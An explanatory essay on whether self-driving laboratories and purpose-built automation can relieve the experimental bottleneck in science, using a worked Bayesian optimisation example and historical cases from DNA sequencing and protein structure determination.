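# Self-driving laboratories and purpose-built lab automation: can they remove the experimental bottleneck without general-purpose robots?

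## What a self-driving laboratory is and the bottleneck it is meant to remove

A self-driving laboratory is a set of automated instruments with software that uses the results of earlier experiments to choose the next one. People set the goal, such as finding the reaction conditions that give the most product or the battery material that conducts best. The instruments weigh, mix and heat the materials and measure the results, and the software then sends instructions for the next experiment. Most such laboratories work in chemistry and materials science.

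Interest in self-driving laboratories has grown because AI systems can now propose hypotheses, molecules and materials much faster than laboratories can test them. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed over 600 scientists, who reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week and that they put most of that time into more research. The journalist Peter Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that about 44% of the 637 scientists said their main bottleneck had moved downstream in the past two years, towards stages such as physical experiments and data collection, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. These figures are based on scientists' impressions rather than counts of experiments, and the online panels used to recruit them may have included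 too many heavy users of AI.

The direction is still what one would expect, given the time and money needed to check an idea. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik (2026) points out that in mathematics and program search a computer can check a candidate answer with almost no effort, so it makes sense to generate huge numbers of candidates and discard nearly all of them. In biomedicine each test is slow and expensive, and its result often only partly settles the question.

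### The closed loop

A closed-loop laboratory designs an experiment, runs it, analyses the result and designs the next one, without human decisions in between. *ChemOS*, a paper on software for running such laboratories, contrasts this with combinatorial chemistry, where researchers plan every experiment before the first one starts. A robot can carry out such a plan all night without human help and without ever changing it. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) counts laboratory automation as a self-driving laboratory only when the loop also includes selecting and interpreting experiments.

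A laboratory can therefore automate the running of experiments without automating the choice of which to run, and vice versa. A drug-screening robot that tests every compound in a collection runs experiments but does not choose among them. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Aspuru-Guzik, 2026) reports the opposite case, in which an AI agent chose which samples to measure but the results came from a replay of old data from a chemical analyser. The agent reached the best reaction condition at about its seventh measurement, compared with an average of 14.5 for a random order.

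Many laboratories called self-driving have automated running experiments more than choosing them. According to *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* (2026), a person usually still decides whether the proposed experiments are feasible, useful and informative.

### Bayesian optimisation, in one small example

Bayesian optimisation is the most common method for choosing experiments. *Toward self-driving laboratory 2.0 for chemistry and materials discovery* (Lee, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) describes its two parts: a surrogate model, which statistically approximates how results depend on conditions, and an acquisition function, a rule that uses the model's output to choose an experiment.

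Suppose a chemist wants the highest yield of a dye and can vary two things: the temperature, from 50 to 90 °C in steps of 5, and the amount of catalyst, from 1% to 5% in steps of 1. That makes 45 possible experiments. The laboratory has run five of them (all the numbers here are invented):

| Temperature | Catalyst | Yield |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 °C | 1% | 22% |
| 50 °C | 4% | 35% |
| 70 °C | 2% | 58% |
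| 80 °C | 3% | 64% |
| 90 °C | 1% | 41% |

The surrogate model fits a smooth surface to these results. For each of the 40 untested combinations it gives a predicted yield and an uncertainty, which is small near the tested points and grows with distance from them. Take two candidates. At 75 °C with 3% catalyst, close to the two best results, the model predicts 66% with an uncertainty of 3 points. At 90 °C with 5% catalyst, a corner where the laboratory has measured nothing, it predicts 55% with an uncertainty of 12. One common acquisition function is:

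score = predicted yield + 2 × uncertainty

The candidate at 75 °C scores 66 + 6 = 72, and the one at 90 °C scores 55 + 24 = 79. The software picks 90 °C despite its lower predicted yield, because the true yield there could plausibly be far above anything measured so far.

The laboratory runs the experiment and gets a disappointing 48%. In the second round, the model fits its surface to all six results, which lowers the scores for conditions near the new point. At 85 °C with 5% catalyst, the neighboring condition, the model now predicts a yield of 50% with an uncertainty of 4, for a score of 58. The prediction at 75 °C with 3% catalyst has barely changed, at 65% with an uncertainty of 3, for a score of 71. The software therefore picks 75 °C, and the laboratory measures 70%, the best yield so far, after seven of 45 possible experiments.

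The 70% result is not guaranteed to be the best of the 45, and the procedure depends a good deal on human judgement. If the chemist had multiplied the uncertainty by 1 instead of 2, the first-round scores would have been 69 and 67, and the software would have tested the safe candidate first. The chemist also chose the variables and their ranges, so this search cannot find out whether the dye would form much better in another solvent.

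Real campaigns have more variables and often mix methods. In *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory*, Fei, Rendy and colleagues (2026) searched for battery materials with a robotic laboratory at Berkeley that works inside a glovebox, a sealed cabinet filled with nitrogen. After 289 samples, they added a Bayesian model, which proposed 40 compositions that combined good predicted performance with high uncertainty. A large language model then chose from these, sometimes making small changes.

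### Levels of autonomy

*Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories* (Tobias and Wahab, 2025), a review in *Royal Society Open Science*, sets out five levels of autonomy adapted from the scale for self-driving cars.

| Level | Name | What the system does | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Assisted operation | Helps with single tasks | Liquid handler, a machine that measures and moves set volumes of liquid |
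| 2 | Partial autonomy | Takes over at least one intellectual task, such as drafting a protocol | Aquarium, a program for planning laboratory work |
| 3 | Conditional autonomy | Runs the full cycle and learns from the results; people step in only for anomalies | A mobile robot chemist from 2020 |
| 4 | High autonomy | Also writes protocols and revises the hypotheses that people gave it | Adam and Eve, two "robot scientists" in biology |
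| 5 | Full autonomy | Does research from a high-level goal | None as of 2025 |

Level 3 is the minimum for a self-driving laboratory, and most current ones are at that level. The dye example would qualify if machines did the mixing and measuring. Tobias and Wahab also place a Japanese system from 1988 at Level 3. In that system, a robot arm moved the samples, an instrument measured how far each reaction had gone, and software adjusted the reaction time or the amount of one reagent. Tobias has since told Pharmaceutical Technology that some developers may be approaching Level 5.

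What a level means depends on whose scale it comes from. Fox and Martens (2026), in *Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories*, use Level 3 for laboratories that people operate remotely and reserve Level 4 for the closed loop. *Cross-disciplinary perspectives on the potential for artificial intelligence across chemistry* puts the mobile robot chemist at Level 4, while Tobias and Wahab put it at Level 3. The scales are hard to compare partly because a single scale has to rank manual work and decisions together.

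*Self-Driving Laboratories for Chemistry and Materials Science* (Tom, Schmid and colleagues, 2024) scores hardware and software separately, each from 0 to 3. Hardware scores 0 when people run the experiments by hand and 3 when they only restock, reset and maintain the machines. Software scores 0 when people choose the experiments, 1 when a computer chooses one round of them, and 2 when it chooses many rounds in a closed loop. At 3, the computer also sets the search space, meaning the variables and ranges that the chemist fixed in the dye example. An overall Level 4 requires at least a 2 on both scores, and Level 5 requires a 3 on both.

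Tobias and Wahab prefer this scheme and think that the software score matters more for science, because laboratory robots almost never do a task that a person could not. This argument is fair for a single task but less convincing for large numbers of tasks. The drug company Recursion has a robotic system that can run up to 2.2 million experiments a week, according to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*, and no plausible number of technicians could match it. A higher level also does not necessarily make a laboratory more useful. Fox and Martens say that a well-run line of robots with a fixed program may be worth more to a research centre than a fragile prototype that chooses its own experiments.

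### Purpose-built machines and general-purpose robots

Purpose-built automation means machines that engineers build or arrange for a fixed family of procedures. A general-purpose robot, humanoid or not, could take on new manual tasks in a laboratory built for people, without new engineering for each one.

A robot arm that repeats taught positions on a lab bench counts as purpose-built automation, even if it looks general-purpose and a car factory uses the same model for welding. It reaches for the positions an engineer recorded for each vial, so if someone moves the rack five centimetres, the arm misses the vials.

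Much of a laboratory has to be designed to fit its robot, as in the Berkeley glovebox, where two fixed arms serve five workstations. The designers sank the mixer into a well in the floor, since the arm only needs to reach it from above, and stacked the crucibles and vials on racks that the robot can pull out like drawers. People still seal the samples by hand before X-ray diffraction, which identifies a crystal from the way it scatters X-rays. Fei and colleagues write that they could have automated the whole sequence but left some steps manual for reasons of cost, robustness and flexibility.

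A robot is purpose-built, in the sense used here, if it needs software and integration work before it can carry out a new procedure, whatever its price. Tobias and Wahab put specialised commercial equipment at upwards of $1 million and mass-produced robots, which they call general-purpose, at as little as $10,000. But a buyer of the cheaper robot must still pay for software and integration, and often gets fewer experiments out of it. Bai, Zhao and colleagues note in *Self-Building Labs* that giving a self-driving laboratory a new capability usually takes specialist engineering.

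### Throughput and latency

A laboratory can get faster by raising its throughput, the number of experiments it finishes per unit of time, or by lowering its latency, the time from starting an experiment to having its result.

If a material must bake for 20 hours, a laboratory with one single-sample furnace gets one result every 20 hours, and a laboratory with a hundred such furnaces gets a hundred. A search that needs ten rounds, each building on the last, still takes at least 200 hours in either laboratory, because extra furnaces do not shorten the bake. They allow more experiments per round, which may reduce the number of rounds, but the software must then choose a hundred experiments at once, before seeing any of their results.

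The Berkeley glovebox has nearly this problem. Fei and colleagues report an average of 19 minutes per sample for dispensing powder, 20 for mixing, and 37 for grinding and preparation after heating, while one heating cycle takes 21 hours on average. The two furnaces hold up to six samples each, so the laboratory can heat at most 12 samples in 21 hours, or about 14 a day. Samples in the same furnace must also share a heating programme, which limits the experiments the software can usefully select.

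More furnaces would help only up to a point. Six would hold 36 samples, but grinding and preparing those one at a time, at 37 minutes each, would take about 22 hours, so samples would then queue at the grinder.

When chemistry or biology determines how long a round of experiments takes, a laboratory can still try to learn more from each round. Lee and colleagues therefore consider the information gained per experiment and the efficiency of turning data into knowledge, as well as the number of experiments per unit of time. Automating the choice of experiments, if done well, is one way to gain more information from each.

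### Enough experiments, and faster research

Whether purpose-built machines can remove the experimental bottleneck depends on whether they can carry out enough of the experiments that research needs, and whether doing so would speed up research as a whole.

James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that automated laboratories can still do only limited kinds of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder. Most self-driving laboratories run optimisations like the one with the dye, which Tobias and Wahab consider easy targets because the problem is well defined and the algorithms already exist. Such problems are less common in biology, where experiments also tend to take longer and a robot that keeps opening cell cultures risks contaminating them. Fox and Martens add that systems that do well at one objective usually need re-engineering for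 another, and that clogs and precipitates that an experienced technician would deal with can stop a machine.

Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, warn that gains in some scientific tasks may do little for overall progress if other essential tasks remain bottlenecks. They are writing about AI assistance, but the point also applies to robots. Andrew Beam, chief technology officer of the start-up Lila Sciences, told Scientific American that most Nobel-level discoveries are "not throughput-limited; they are intelligence-limited". Beam has a commercial reason to think so, because Lila builds AI for scientific reasoning. Gerbrand Ceder, who runs Berkeley's A-Lab, gives a reason to expect more from speed. He says that people who wait three months for an answer lose interest in the question, and that people who get answers quickly start to ask different ones. This benefit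 depends on how long each answer takes, and extra machines alone may not shorten that time.

The answers may well differ by field, so individual cases matter. Some machines thoroughly automated one kind of work, such as sequencing DNA, determining protein structures or screening drugs. Others also automated some of the choice of experiments: Adam and Eve, cloud laboratories that take instructions over a network, the A-Lab (whose early results other scientists disputed), flow reactors, and synchrotron X-ray beamlines.

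## DNA sequencing: cheaper data by removing handling steps

DNA sequencing means reading the order of the four chemical bases (A, C, G and T) along a piece of DNA. It is probably the best precedent for speeding up science with purpose-built instruments. The US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), which funded much of the work, put the cost of sequencing a human genome at about $95 million in September 2001 and $562 in May 2022. Laboratories used many robots, but the cost fell fastest when a new chemistry made much of the robots' work unnecessary.

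### Sanger sequencing by hand

Frederick Sanger's method dates from the late 1970s and dominated sequencing for almost three decades (Stranneheim and Lundeberg, 2012, *Stepping stones in DNA sequencing*). An enzyme copies a strand of DNA one base at a time until it adds one of a few altered bases, which stops the copying. If some of the As supplied to the enzyme are altered, the copies end at different As in the sequence, and their lengths give the positions of the As.

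A technician who wanted to read one fragment had to do roughly the following:

1. Grow bacteria that carry the fragment, and purify the DNA from them.
2. Set up four tubes, one for each base, with the DNA, the enzyme, the ordinary bases (one of them radioactive) and a little of one altered base.
3. Pour a thin slab of gel between two glass plates and wait for it to set.
4. Load the four tubes into four neighbouring lanes and apply a voltage, which pulls short copies through the gel faster than long ones.
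5. Lay X-ray film on the gel, develop it, and read the dark bands in order of length, noting the lane of each.

All this gave a few hundred bases. A human genome has about three billion, and a laboratory has to read each stretch several times to catch errors and let software join overlapping reads. NHGRI's *Cost Categories*, which explains the institute's accounting, assumes Sanger reads of 500 to 600 bases and six-fold coverage, or an average of six reads per base. At 500 bases a read, that comes to 36 million reads, or 144 million gel lanes at four lanes each.

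### Capillaries and colony pickers

Chemists first cut the work by giving each altered base its own fluorescent colour. One tube and one lane could then replace four of each, and a detector could read the colours as the copies passed. In the late 1990s, new machines replaced the slab with capillaries, which are hair-thin tubes. The machines filled the capillaries with gel and loaded the samples, so nobody had to do either by hand. A common model read 96 samples at a time from a microplate, a standard plastic plate with 96 or more small wells.

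To prepare DNA for sequencing, genome centres inserted fragments of it into bacteria and spread the bacteria on dishes, where each bacterium grew into a colony with copies of a single fragment. Technicians traditionally moved colonies one by one with toothpicks. At the large centres, colony-picking robots found the colonies with a camera and moved them into microplates with metal pins, while other robots pipetted the reagents and carried plates between machines.

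These robots made the technicians' movements faster, but each fragment still needed at least one movement of its own. Even if a centre read every fragment from both ends, it needed 18 million colonies and 375,000 runs of a 96-capillary machine to produce 36 million reads. The Human Genome Project, the international effort that produced the first human sequence this way, took 13 years and $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars, according to Wetterstrand and LoTempio in *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*. That sum includes mapping, early technology development and practice on other species. The working draft of 2000 alone cost about $300 million.

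### Millions of reactions on one surface

The method that became dominant came from Solexa, a small company that Illumina later bought, and reached the market in 2006. It reads DNA on a flow cell, a glass slide that liquids can wash over.

A laboratory first makes a library by breaking the DNA into fragments and attaching adaptors, short pieces of known DNA, to their ends. When the library washes over the flow cell, the adaptors stick to matching strands on the glass. An enzyme then copies each fragment in place to form a cluster of identical molecules. *Next Generation DNA Sequencing and the Future of Genomic Medicine* reports that an early Illumina machine had more than 50 million clusters on one flow cell, each with over a thousand copies.

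To read the clusters, the machine floods the slide with the four bases, each labelled with its own colour and carrying a removable block that prevents a second base from attaching. Every cluster takes up one base. A camera photographs the slide, a chemical removes the colours and blocks, and the cycle repeats. After 75 cycles, the machine has read 75 bases from each of the 50 million clusters.

The clusters replace the bacterial colonies, but nobody has to pick, grow or purify them, because each cluster's position in the photographs identifies it. NHGRI assumes 30-fold coverage for these shorter reads, so a genome needs 1.2 billion reads of 75 bases, about 33 times as many as with Sanger's method. Twenty-four flow cells with 50 million clusters each can supply them, whereas Sanger's method needs 375,000 capillary runs for its smaller number of reads.

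The new method increased throughput, but at first its reads were short and its runs were slow. The first reads were only 30 to 36 bases long, which Stranneheim and Lundeberg note is shorter than Sanger and a colleague had managed in 1975. A capillary run took a few hours, while a fast Illumina machine of 2012 needed 27 hours for a human genome.

Short reads are also hard to assemble without a reference, so laboratories usually align them with the sequence that the Human Genome Project produced. The cheap genomes of the 2010s therefore depended on that earlier, expensive one, which is why Wetterstrand and LoTempio write that the $1,000 genome "is really the $1000 alignment".

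### The cost of a genome since 2001

NHGRI collected these costs from the sequencing centres it funded. They include labour, chemicals, overheads and a share of the cost of the instruments. The figures are for Sanger sequencing on capillary machines until October 2007, and for the newer methods from January 2008. The last column gives the average yearly fall in cost since the row above.

| Date | Cost per human genome | Average yearly fall |
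| --- | --- | --- |
| September 2001 | $95,263,072 | |
| October 2007 | $7,147,571 | 35% |
| October 2011 | $7,743 | 82% |
| July 2015 | $1,363 | 37% |
| May 2022 | $562 | 12% |

One year at the 82% rate of decline cut the cost about as much as four years at the 35% rate. If the centres' costs had kept falling by 35% a year after 2007, a genome would still have cost about $1.3 million in October 2011.

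The first period roughly shows what automation can do around an unchanged chemistry, and a 35% annual fall in cost is a good result. That figure probably overstates the robots' contribution, since larger scale, better reagents and experience also lowered costs. NHGRI also narrowed the range of expenses it tracked in those years, which may account for some of the fall. But the series starts too late to show most of what the centres gained by switching from slab gels to capillaries.

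The table understates how much the chemistry changed after 2007, because the assumed coverage rose from six-fold to 30-fold. Over the next four years, the cost of a million raw bases fell from $397 to about 9 cents, an average drop of 88% a year.

The cost dropped from $4,211 to $1,363 between April and July 2015, when Illumina's HiSeq X Ten system came into use. Wetterstrand and LoTempio say the system's chemistry was largely unchanged and attribute the gain to running many instruments in parallel. Buying more machines can evidently cut costs by a factor of three, at least once each machine handles millions of fragments at a time.

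### Prices and machines in 2025 and 2026

Manufacturers have continued to cut prices since the series ended. Baker City Herald's *Ultima Genomics increases output by over 50% and lowers sequencing costs* (2025) reports that Ultima Genomics, an American company, offered an $80 genome in February 2025. Ultima Genomics (2026) announced a $60 genome in October 2026. Roche (2026) launched a competing machine, the Axelios 1, in June. A run costs $2,400, or $150 a genome according to the genomics blog Omics! Omics! (2026), and a Roche (2026) brochure lists a throughput of about 16 genomes per four-hour run. *Guggenheim maintains Illumina stock Buy rating following Roche’s AXELIOS pricing* (2025) reports a price of around $2 per billion bases for Illumina's large machines, or about $180 for a genome at 30-fold coverage.

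These prices seem to cover mainly chemicals and other consumables, so they are not directly comparable with NHGRI's $562. The instrument's cost per genome depends on how many genomes the laboratory sequences. Ultima's largest model costs $1.25 million and can sequence more than 60,000 genomes a year, according to Ultima Genomics (2026). At that volume, spreading the price over three years, as in NHGRI's accounts, adds about $7 a genome. A laboratory with a tenth as many samples would pay about $69 a genome for the machine, more than for the sequencing itself.

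Cheap genomes also differ in quality. Illumina (2025) points out that Ultima's accuracy figures for an earlier machine left out 4.2% of the genome, and reports that on the full benchmark, that machine made six times as many single-base errors as Illumina's. Illumina competes with Ultima, and Ultima has since changed its chemistry.

In a small, recent example, Ultima Genomics automated an awkward step and then got rid of it. Its sequencing method needs many copies of each DNA fragment on a tiny bead. Ultima used to make them by emulsion PCR, which copies each fragment inside its own droplet of water in oil. Many technicians hate working with emulsions, so Ultima built a robot to do it. Customers then had to buy and house a second very large machine and worry about whether it could keep up with the sequencer, according to *Ultima Genomics Solaris 2.0* (Omics! Omics!, 2026). In February 2026,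 Ultima introduced a reaction that needs no emulsion and runs on an ordinary liquid handler. Ultima Genomics' *Solaris 2.0 Max* reports 10 minutes of hands-on time in a seven-hour process.

Cheap sequencing can also make other steps unnecessary. The University of Minnesota's genomics centre used to isolate selected parts of the genome before sequencing them. Its director, Kenny Beckman, says in CLP's *UG 100 Solaris Increases Output, Lowers Sequencing Costs* that for some projects it is now cheaper and simpler to sequence the whole genome.

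### Why this worked for DNA

DNA is an unusually uniform material. Fragments from a honeybee and a tumour have different sequences but nearly the same chemistry, so once they carry the same adaptors, one enzyme in one liquid can copy them all. Most experiments involve less uniform materials. The battery materials in the Berkeley glovebox, for example, each need their own mixture of powders, so a lab can't put 50 million of them on a slide and treat them alike.

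The output is also digital. Each read is a string of the letters A, C, G and T, and software can use them to work out where the read belongs, so the fragments can land anywhere on the flow cell. Repeated reads correct many of the random errors. Laboratories can even mix DNA from different people if they first add a short identifying sequence to each person's fragments, which software then uses to sort the reads. Ultima sells a set of 384 such labels. Because the labels are attached to the DNA, a robot doesn't have to keep track of a separate tube for each person after mixing.

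Finally, many people wanted the same measurement. NHGRI's budget for sequencing centres peaked at $199 million in 2002, and the centres used the same machines for chickens, sea urchins, microbes and cancers. A company could therefore spend heavily on one assay and expect to recover the money. Researchers have since widened the market by turning other questions into sequencing problems. For instance, they find out which genes a cell is using by converting its RNA into DNA and sequencing that. The start-up Markov Bio, in an essay, calls sequencing a "metatool" for this reason.

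The same essay quotes a history of single-cell measurement in which robots were again an intermediate step. Liquid-handling robots raised the number of cells in a study to several thousand. Droplets and tiny wells, which capture cells at random, then raised it to tens of thousands, and methods that attach a DNA label inside each cell raised it to hundreds of thousands.

Both histories suggest looking for a different assay that makes a tedious procedure unnecessary before building a robot to perform it. It is less clear how often such an assay can be found. Few experiments have a uniform material, a digital result and such a large market, and where every sample needs different treatment, a machine or person must still handle each one.

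### The steps that stayed slow

As sequencing became cheaper, the supply of well-described patients became a larger constraint. To obtain DNA for medical studies, researchers still have to find suitable patients, get their consent, take blood or tissue and record their state of health. When NHGRI's centres moved on to common diseases in 2015, they chose projects partly by whether tens or hundreds of thousands of samples were available. They also began reporting monthly on the samples, including sex, ethnicity, disease status and type of consent.

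Library preparation remains a separate job, though large laboratories automate much of it. Gene by Gene, one of Ultima's customers, processes over 100,000 whole-genome samples a month. Improvements to library preparation can add steps as well as remove them. Some fragments have only one adaptor and can take up space on the flow cell without producing a useful read. Omics! Omics!'s *ASHG Notes* (2026) describes a new kit that removes these by copying the fragments and then pulling out the complete ones with a disabled form of Cas9, the gene-editing protein. This should improve the data, but it adds more chemistry before sequencing.

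In many experiments, growing the cells takes much longer than reading their DNA. *Sequencing Costs*, a budgeting guide, estimates 24 to 48 hours for a sequencing run and one to three weeks for cell culture. If the culture takes two weeks and the run takes one day, an instantaneous sequencer would shorten the experiment from 15 days to 14, not counting preparation.

NHGRI's figures leave out genome assembly, variant identification and interpretation of the variants. Human Longevity (2026) sells a finished clinical-grade genome for $599, four to ten times the $60 to $150 that Ultima's and Roche's platform prices imply. The difference presumably covers sample handling, analysis and profit.

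More money for analysis would not settle every question, because biologists often do not know what a sequence does. McCarty writes in *Levers for Biological Progress* that "our ability to read DNA has outstripped our ability to understand DNA". Even *E. coli*, the most studied microbe, has hundreds of genes with unknown functions. To learn what a gene does, researchers usually have to change it and watch what happens. These experiments can be slow because inserting new DNA into cells can take up to a week, and human cells divide only about once a day.

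Getting from a genome to a treatment takes even longer. The Human Genome Project helped scientists identify thousands of mutations that cause disease, but a mutation is at most a hint about where a drug might act. Markov Bio concludes that medicine has not sped up in proportion to basic biology. Drug companies do not get thousands of times more new drugs per dollar than in 2001. Researchers still have to find a compound and test it in cells, animals and people, and cheaper sequencing does not speed up the course of a disease such as Alzheimer's, which develops over decades.

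## Protein structures: automated crystallography and electron cryo-microscopy

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. A gene's sequence gives the order of the amino acids but does not directly show how the chain folds. By the late 1990s, biologists were sequencing genes far faster than they could work out the shapes of the corresponding proteins, and several governments funded attempts to automate the work of finding those shapes too. The main American attempt was the Protein Structure Initiative, which the National Institute of General Medical Sciences (NIGMS) funded from 2000 to 2015.

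Protein structure determination was harder to automate than genome sequencing. According to Science (2008), the protein centres had to speed up half a dozen technologies, whereas genome centres mostly had to speed up one. Proteins also lack DNA's uniform chemistry, so a procedure that works for one protein may fail for another.

### From gene to crystal

The main method, X-ray crystallography, needs a crystal in which a huge number of copies of the protein sit in a regular pattern. To get one, a laboratory has to do the following:

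1. Cloning: insert the gene into a piece of DNA that bacteria or other cells will accept.
2. Expression: grow the cells, which then make the protein.
3. Purification: break the cells open and separate the protein from everything else in them.
4. Crystallisation: mix the protein with many different solutions and wait to see whether crystals form in any of them.

Crystallisation is mostly trial and error, and each trial uses up protein that took weeks to make. Robots reduced the amount needed by dispensing drops measured in nanolitres, or millionths of a millilitre. Trying 500 solutions takes half a millilitre of protein at 1,000 nanolitres per trial, but a tenth of that at 100 nanolitres. Other machines photograph the drops at intervals, so nobody has to look at each one through a microscope.

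*The JCSG high-throughput structural biology pipeline* (Elsliger, Deacon and colleagues, 2010) describes how one of the initiative's centres, in California, organised this work. Software first estimated each protein's chance of success. The centre then cloned several versions of each protein, including shortened ones and relatives from other species, in the hope that one would work. It used small test cultures to find which versions were worth growing in quantity. It also recorded more than 500 parameters from over 30 stages in a database, so that staff could rely on measured success rates instead of laboratory folklore. The centre was solving 100 new structures a year by 2005 and more than 200 a few years later.

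### From crystal to structure

Most crystals go to a synchrotron, a ring-shaped particle accelerator that supplies intense X-rays to experimental stations called beamlines. The crystal scatters the X-rays into a pattern of spots, which a detector records as the crystal turns.

Before beamlines had robots, someone had to enter the shielded room around the beam to change each sample. The robot at Stanford's synchrotron changes a sample in about 25 seconds (Russi, Song and colleagues, 2016, *The Stanford Automated Mounter*). *Structural biology at the National Synchrotron Light Source II* describes a newer system in New York State that keeps 384 samples in liquid nitrogen and can screen them all overnight in under 10 hours. An image-recognition model finds the small loop that holds each crystal and lines it up with the beam. If a first scan finds no diffraction, the system skips that sample.

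People still prepare the crystals and load the robot, but they no longer need to travel with their samples. By 2007, about 75% of users of Stanford's synchrotron collected data remotely from their own laboratories, according to NIGMS's *Report of the Protein Structure Initiative Assessment Panel*.

A detector records how bright each spot is but not the phase of the wave, meaning where its peaks fall, and software needs both to locate the atoms. One solution is to grow the protein with selenium in one of its amino acids, because selenium's distinctive scattering of X-rays reveals the phases. All four of the initiative's large centres relied on this method, according to *Facing the phase problem*. Another solution is molecular replacement, which borrows approximate phases from the known structure of a similar protein. Programs such as PHENIX automated much of the calculation, though not for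 the most difficult proteins.

Together, these improvements made protein structures much faster to solve. In the early 1990s, Andrzej Joachimiak and six colleagues needed more than two years to solve GroEL, a large protein that helps other proteins fold. By 2008, Joachimiak ran a centre that solved about 180 structures a year, and he told Science that something as complex as GroEL would take about two months.

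### Electron cryo-microscopy

Electron cryo-microscopy (cryo-EM) does not require a crystal. A technician spreads a protein solution over a small grid and freezes it so quickly that the water turns to a glass-like solid. An electron microscope photographs many thousands of separate molecules, which lie at different angles, and software combines the pictures into a three-dimensional map.

The grid has thousands of tiny holes with protein in them. Programs such as SerialEM and Leginon move the microscope from hole to hole, focus it and take pictures for hours or days with little supervision. Some newer software also chooses which areas to photograph. But a laboratory must still purify the protein, and it often has to make several grids before one has ice of the right thickness.

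Cryo-EM suits many large or flexible proteins that do not crystallise, and its use has grown quickly. In 2025, it accounted for 45.3% of the structures submitted to the Protein Data Bank, the field's public archive, compared with 53.1% for X-ray crystallography, according to RCSB PDB, the archive's American branch. *A discussion of cryo-EM terminology* projects that cryo-EM will catch up with crystallography in late 2026 or 2027.

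### What the Protein Structure Initiative cost and produced

The initiative's first phase cost $341 million, and NIGMS expected the second to cost $425 million. The third, which began in 2010, had up to $290 million, according to Technology Networks' *NIH Grants Will Advance Studies of the Form and Function of Proteins*. The three phases total about $1.06 billion if the centres spent it all.

RCSB PDB's *Structural Biology Highlights* gives the number of the structures as nearly 7,000, and *Structural genomics and the Protein Data Bank* (Michalska and Joachimiak, 2021) as more than 9,400. The budget, which also covered developing new methods, therefore comes to $112,000 to $151,000 per structure.

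The large centres did better than this average. Supporters told Science that the cost of a structure had dropped from about $250,000 in 2000 to $66,000 in 2008. The second figure is believable, since the four large centres together cost about $40 million a year and solved an average of 135 structures each, or about $74,000 per structure. The claimed drop is about 15% a year, less than half the rate at which sequencing costs fell even before new sequencing chemistry arrived.

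One reason for the difference is that most proteins drop out along the way. The PSI:Biology Network (2017) published counts for each centre in the third phase, and these are the totals for the four large ones:

| Stage reached | Proteins | Share of the previous stage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chosen as a target | 49,678 | |
| Cloned | 38,724 | 78% |
| Expressed | 19,259 | 50% |
| Purified | 10,133 | 53% |
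| Structure in the Protein Data Bank | 1,315 | 13% |

Only 2.6% of the targets led to a structure. This figure somewhat overstates the failure rate, because a centre that cloned five related proteins might have wanted only one structure from them. Nine smaller centres worked on membrane proteins, which sit in the oily outer layer of cells and are hard to purify. They chose 7,904 targets and obtained structures for 24.

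The last row of the table combines several steps, which *Structural genomics of infectious disease drug targets* reports separately for a similar American programme. Of 1,483 purified proteins, 726 had produced usable crystals and 226 of those had produced structures, though some of the rest may still have been in progress.

Robots can set up more attempts, but they cannot make a protein dissolve or crystallise. The NIGMS panel, a group of outside scientists who assessed the initiative in 2007, still considered producing soluble protein the main bottleneck. It found that the initiative had not led to a general solution for difficult proteins, which include many from animals and plants.

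### Whether biologists needed these structures

The centres sorted known protein sequences into families and aimed to solve at least one member of each large family, so that others could model the rest by analogy. They did not focus on proteins that biologists were already studying. By the panel's measure, 71% of the initiative's protein chains were novel, compared with 16% of those from elsewhere.

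The panel nevertheless judged the large centres not cost-effective. It described their structures as "by and large divorced from biological function" and thought the pipeline favoured proteins that were easy to make. The initiative also had no natural end, because sequencing kept revealing new families. Of roughly 300,000 groups of related sequences, about 10,000 had a known structure, and the initiative had supplied about 15% of those.

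Gregory Petsko, a crystallographer at Brandeis University, was harsher. In *An idea whose time has gone* (Petsko, 2007), he argued that solving structures rarely held up a good project, because the bottlenecks were usually biochemical. He added that a correct structure may not be the one a project needs. When Novartis was developing the leukaemia drug Gleevec, the only known structure of its target showed the protein in an open form, but the drug binds to the closed form. Petsko would rather have spent the initiative's $60 million a year on 100 to 200 ordinary research grants.

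Jeremy Berg, then the director of NIGMS, replied that most of the new families had only a few members, so covering the large ones was a realistic goal. He also said that about 35% of the structures had a function known from experiments and another 45% had a function assigned by computer. A rough model can be enough for some purposes, such as seeing where a disease mutation lies.

Other supporters pointed to the methods. Banci, Baumeister and colleagues (2007), in *An idea whose time has come*, found it hard to believe that any crystallographer had gained nothing from advances in protein production and automated data collection. Petsko replied that he had not benefited from them. Some later evidence favours the supporters. Michalska and Joachimiak report that scientists solved about 20 structures of proteins from the SARS virus between 2003 and 2007, but over 1,200 from the Covid-19 virus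 by spring 2021. However, many more laboratories worked on Covid-19, and cryo-EM had improved greatly by then.

NIGMS moved the third phase towards proteins that biologists had requested, then announced in 2013 that it would end the programme. Its advisers had concluded that the programme was successful but had run its course, according to Scientific American's *Two 'Big Science' NIH Programs Get the Ax*.

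The critics had a good case given the evidence in 2007. But they were judging the structures by how much each one helped biologists, and the most important use turned out to be something else.

### How the archive trained AlphaFold

The Protein Data Bank opened in 1971 with seven structures. It held 13,583 at the end of 2000, according to RCSB PDB's *PDB Statistics*. According to *Structural biology*, it held more than 170,000 when Google DeepMind developed AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts a protein's structure from its sequence. The program learned from fewer structures than that because its training data stopped at April 2018. PDBj (2026), the archive's Japanese branch, counted 253,091 entries in May 2026.

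AlphaFold 2 learned from protein sequences paired with their structures. It also used the sequences of related proteins from other species, which cheap sequencing had made plentiful. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a change in one often goes with a change in the other, so comparing related sequences gives clues about the protein's shape.

CASP, a competition held every two years since 1994, let researchers check the predictions fairly. Competitors receive the sequences of proteins whose structures are not yet public, submit predictions, and then see how close they came. The initiative's centres supplied many of these proteins. AlphaFold 2 far outperformed its rivals in the 2020 round. Its public database now has about 200 million predicted structures, more than a thousand for each experimental structure in the archive at the time.

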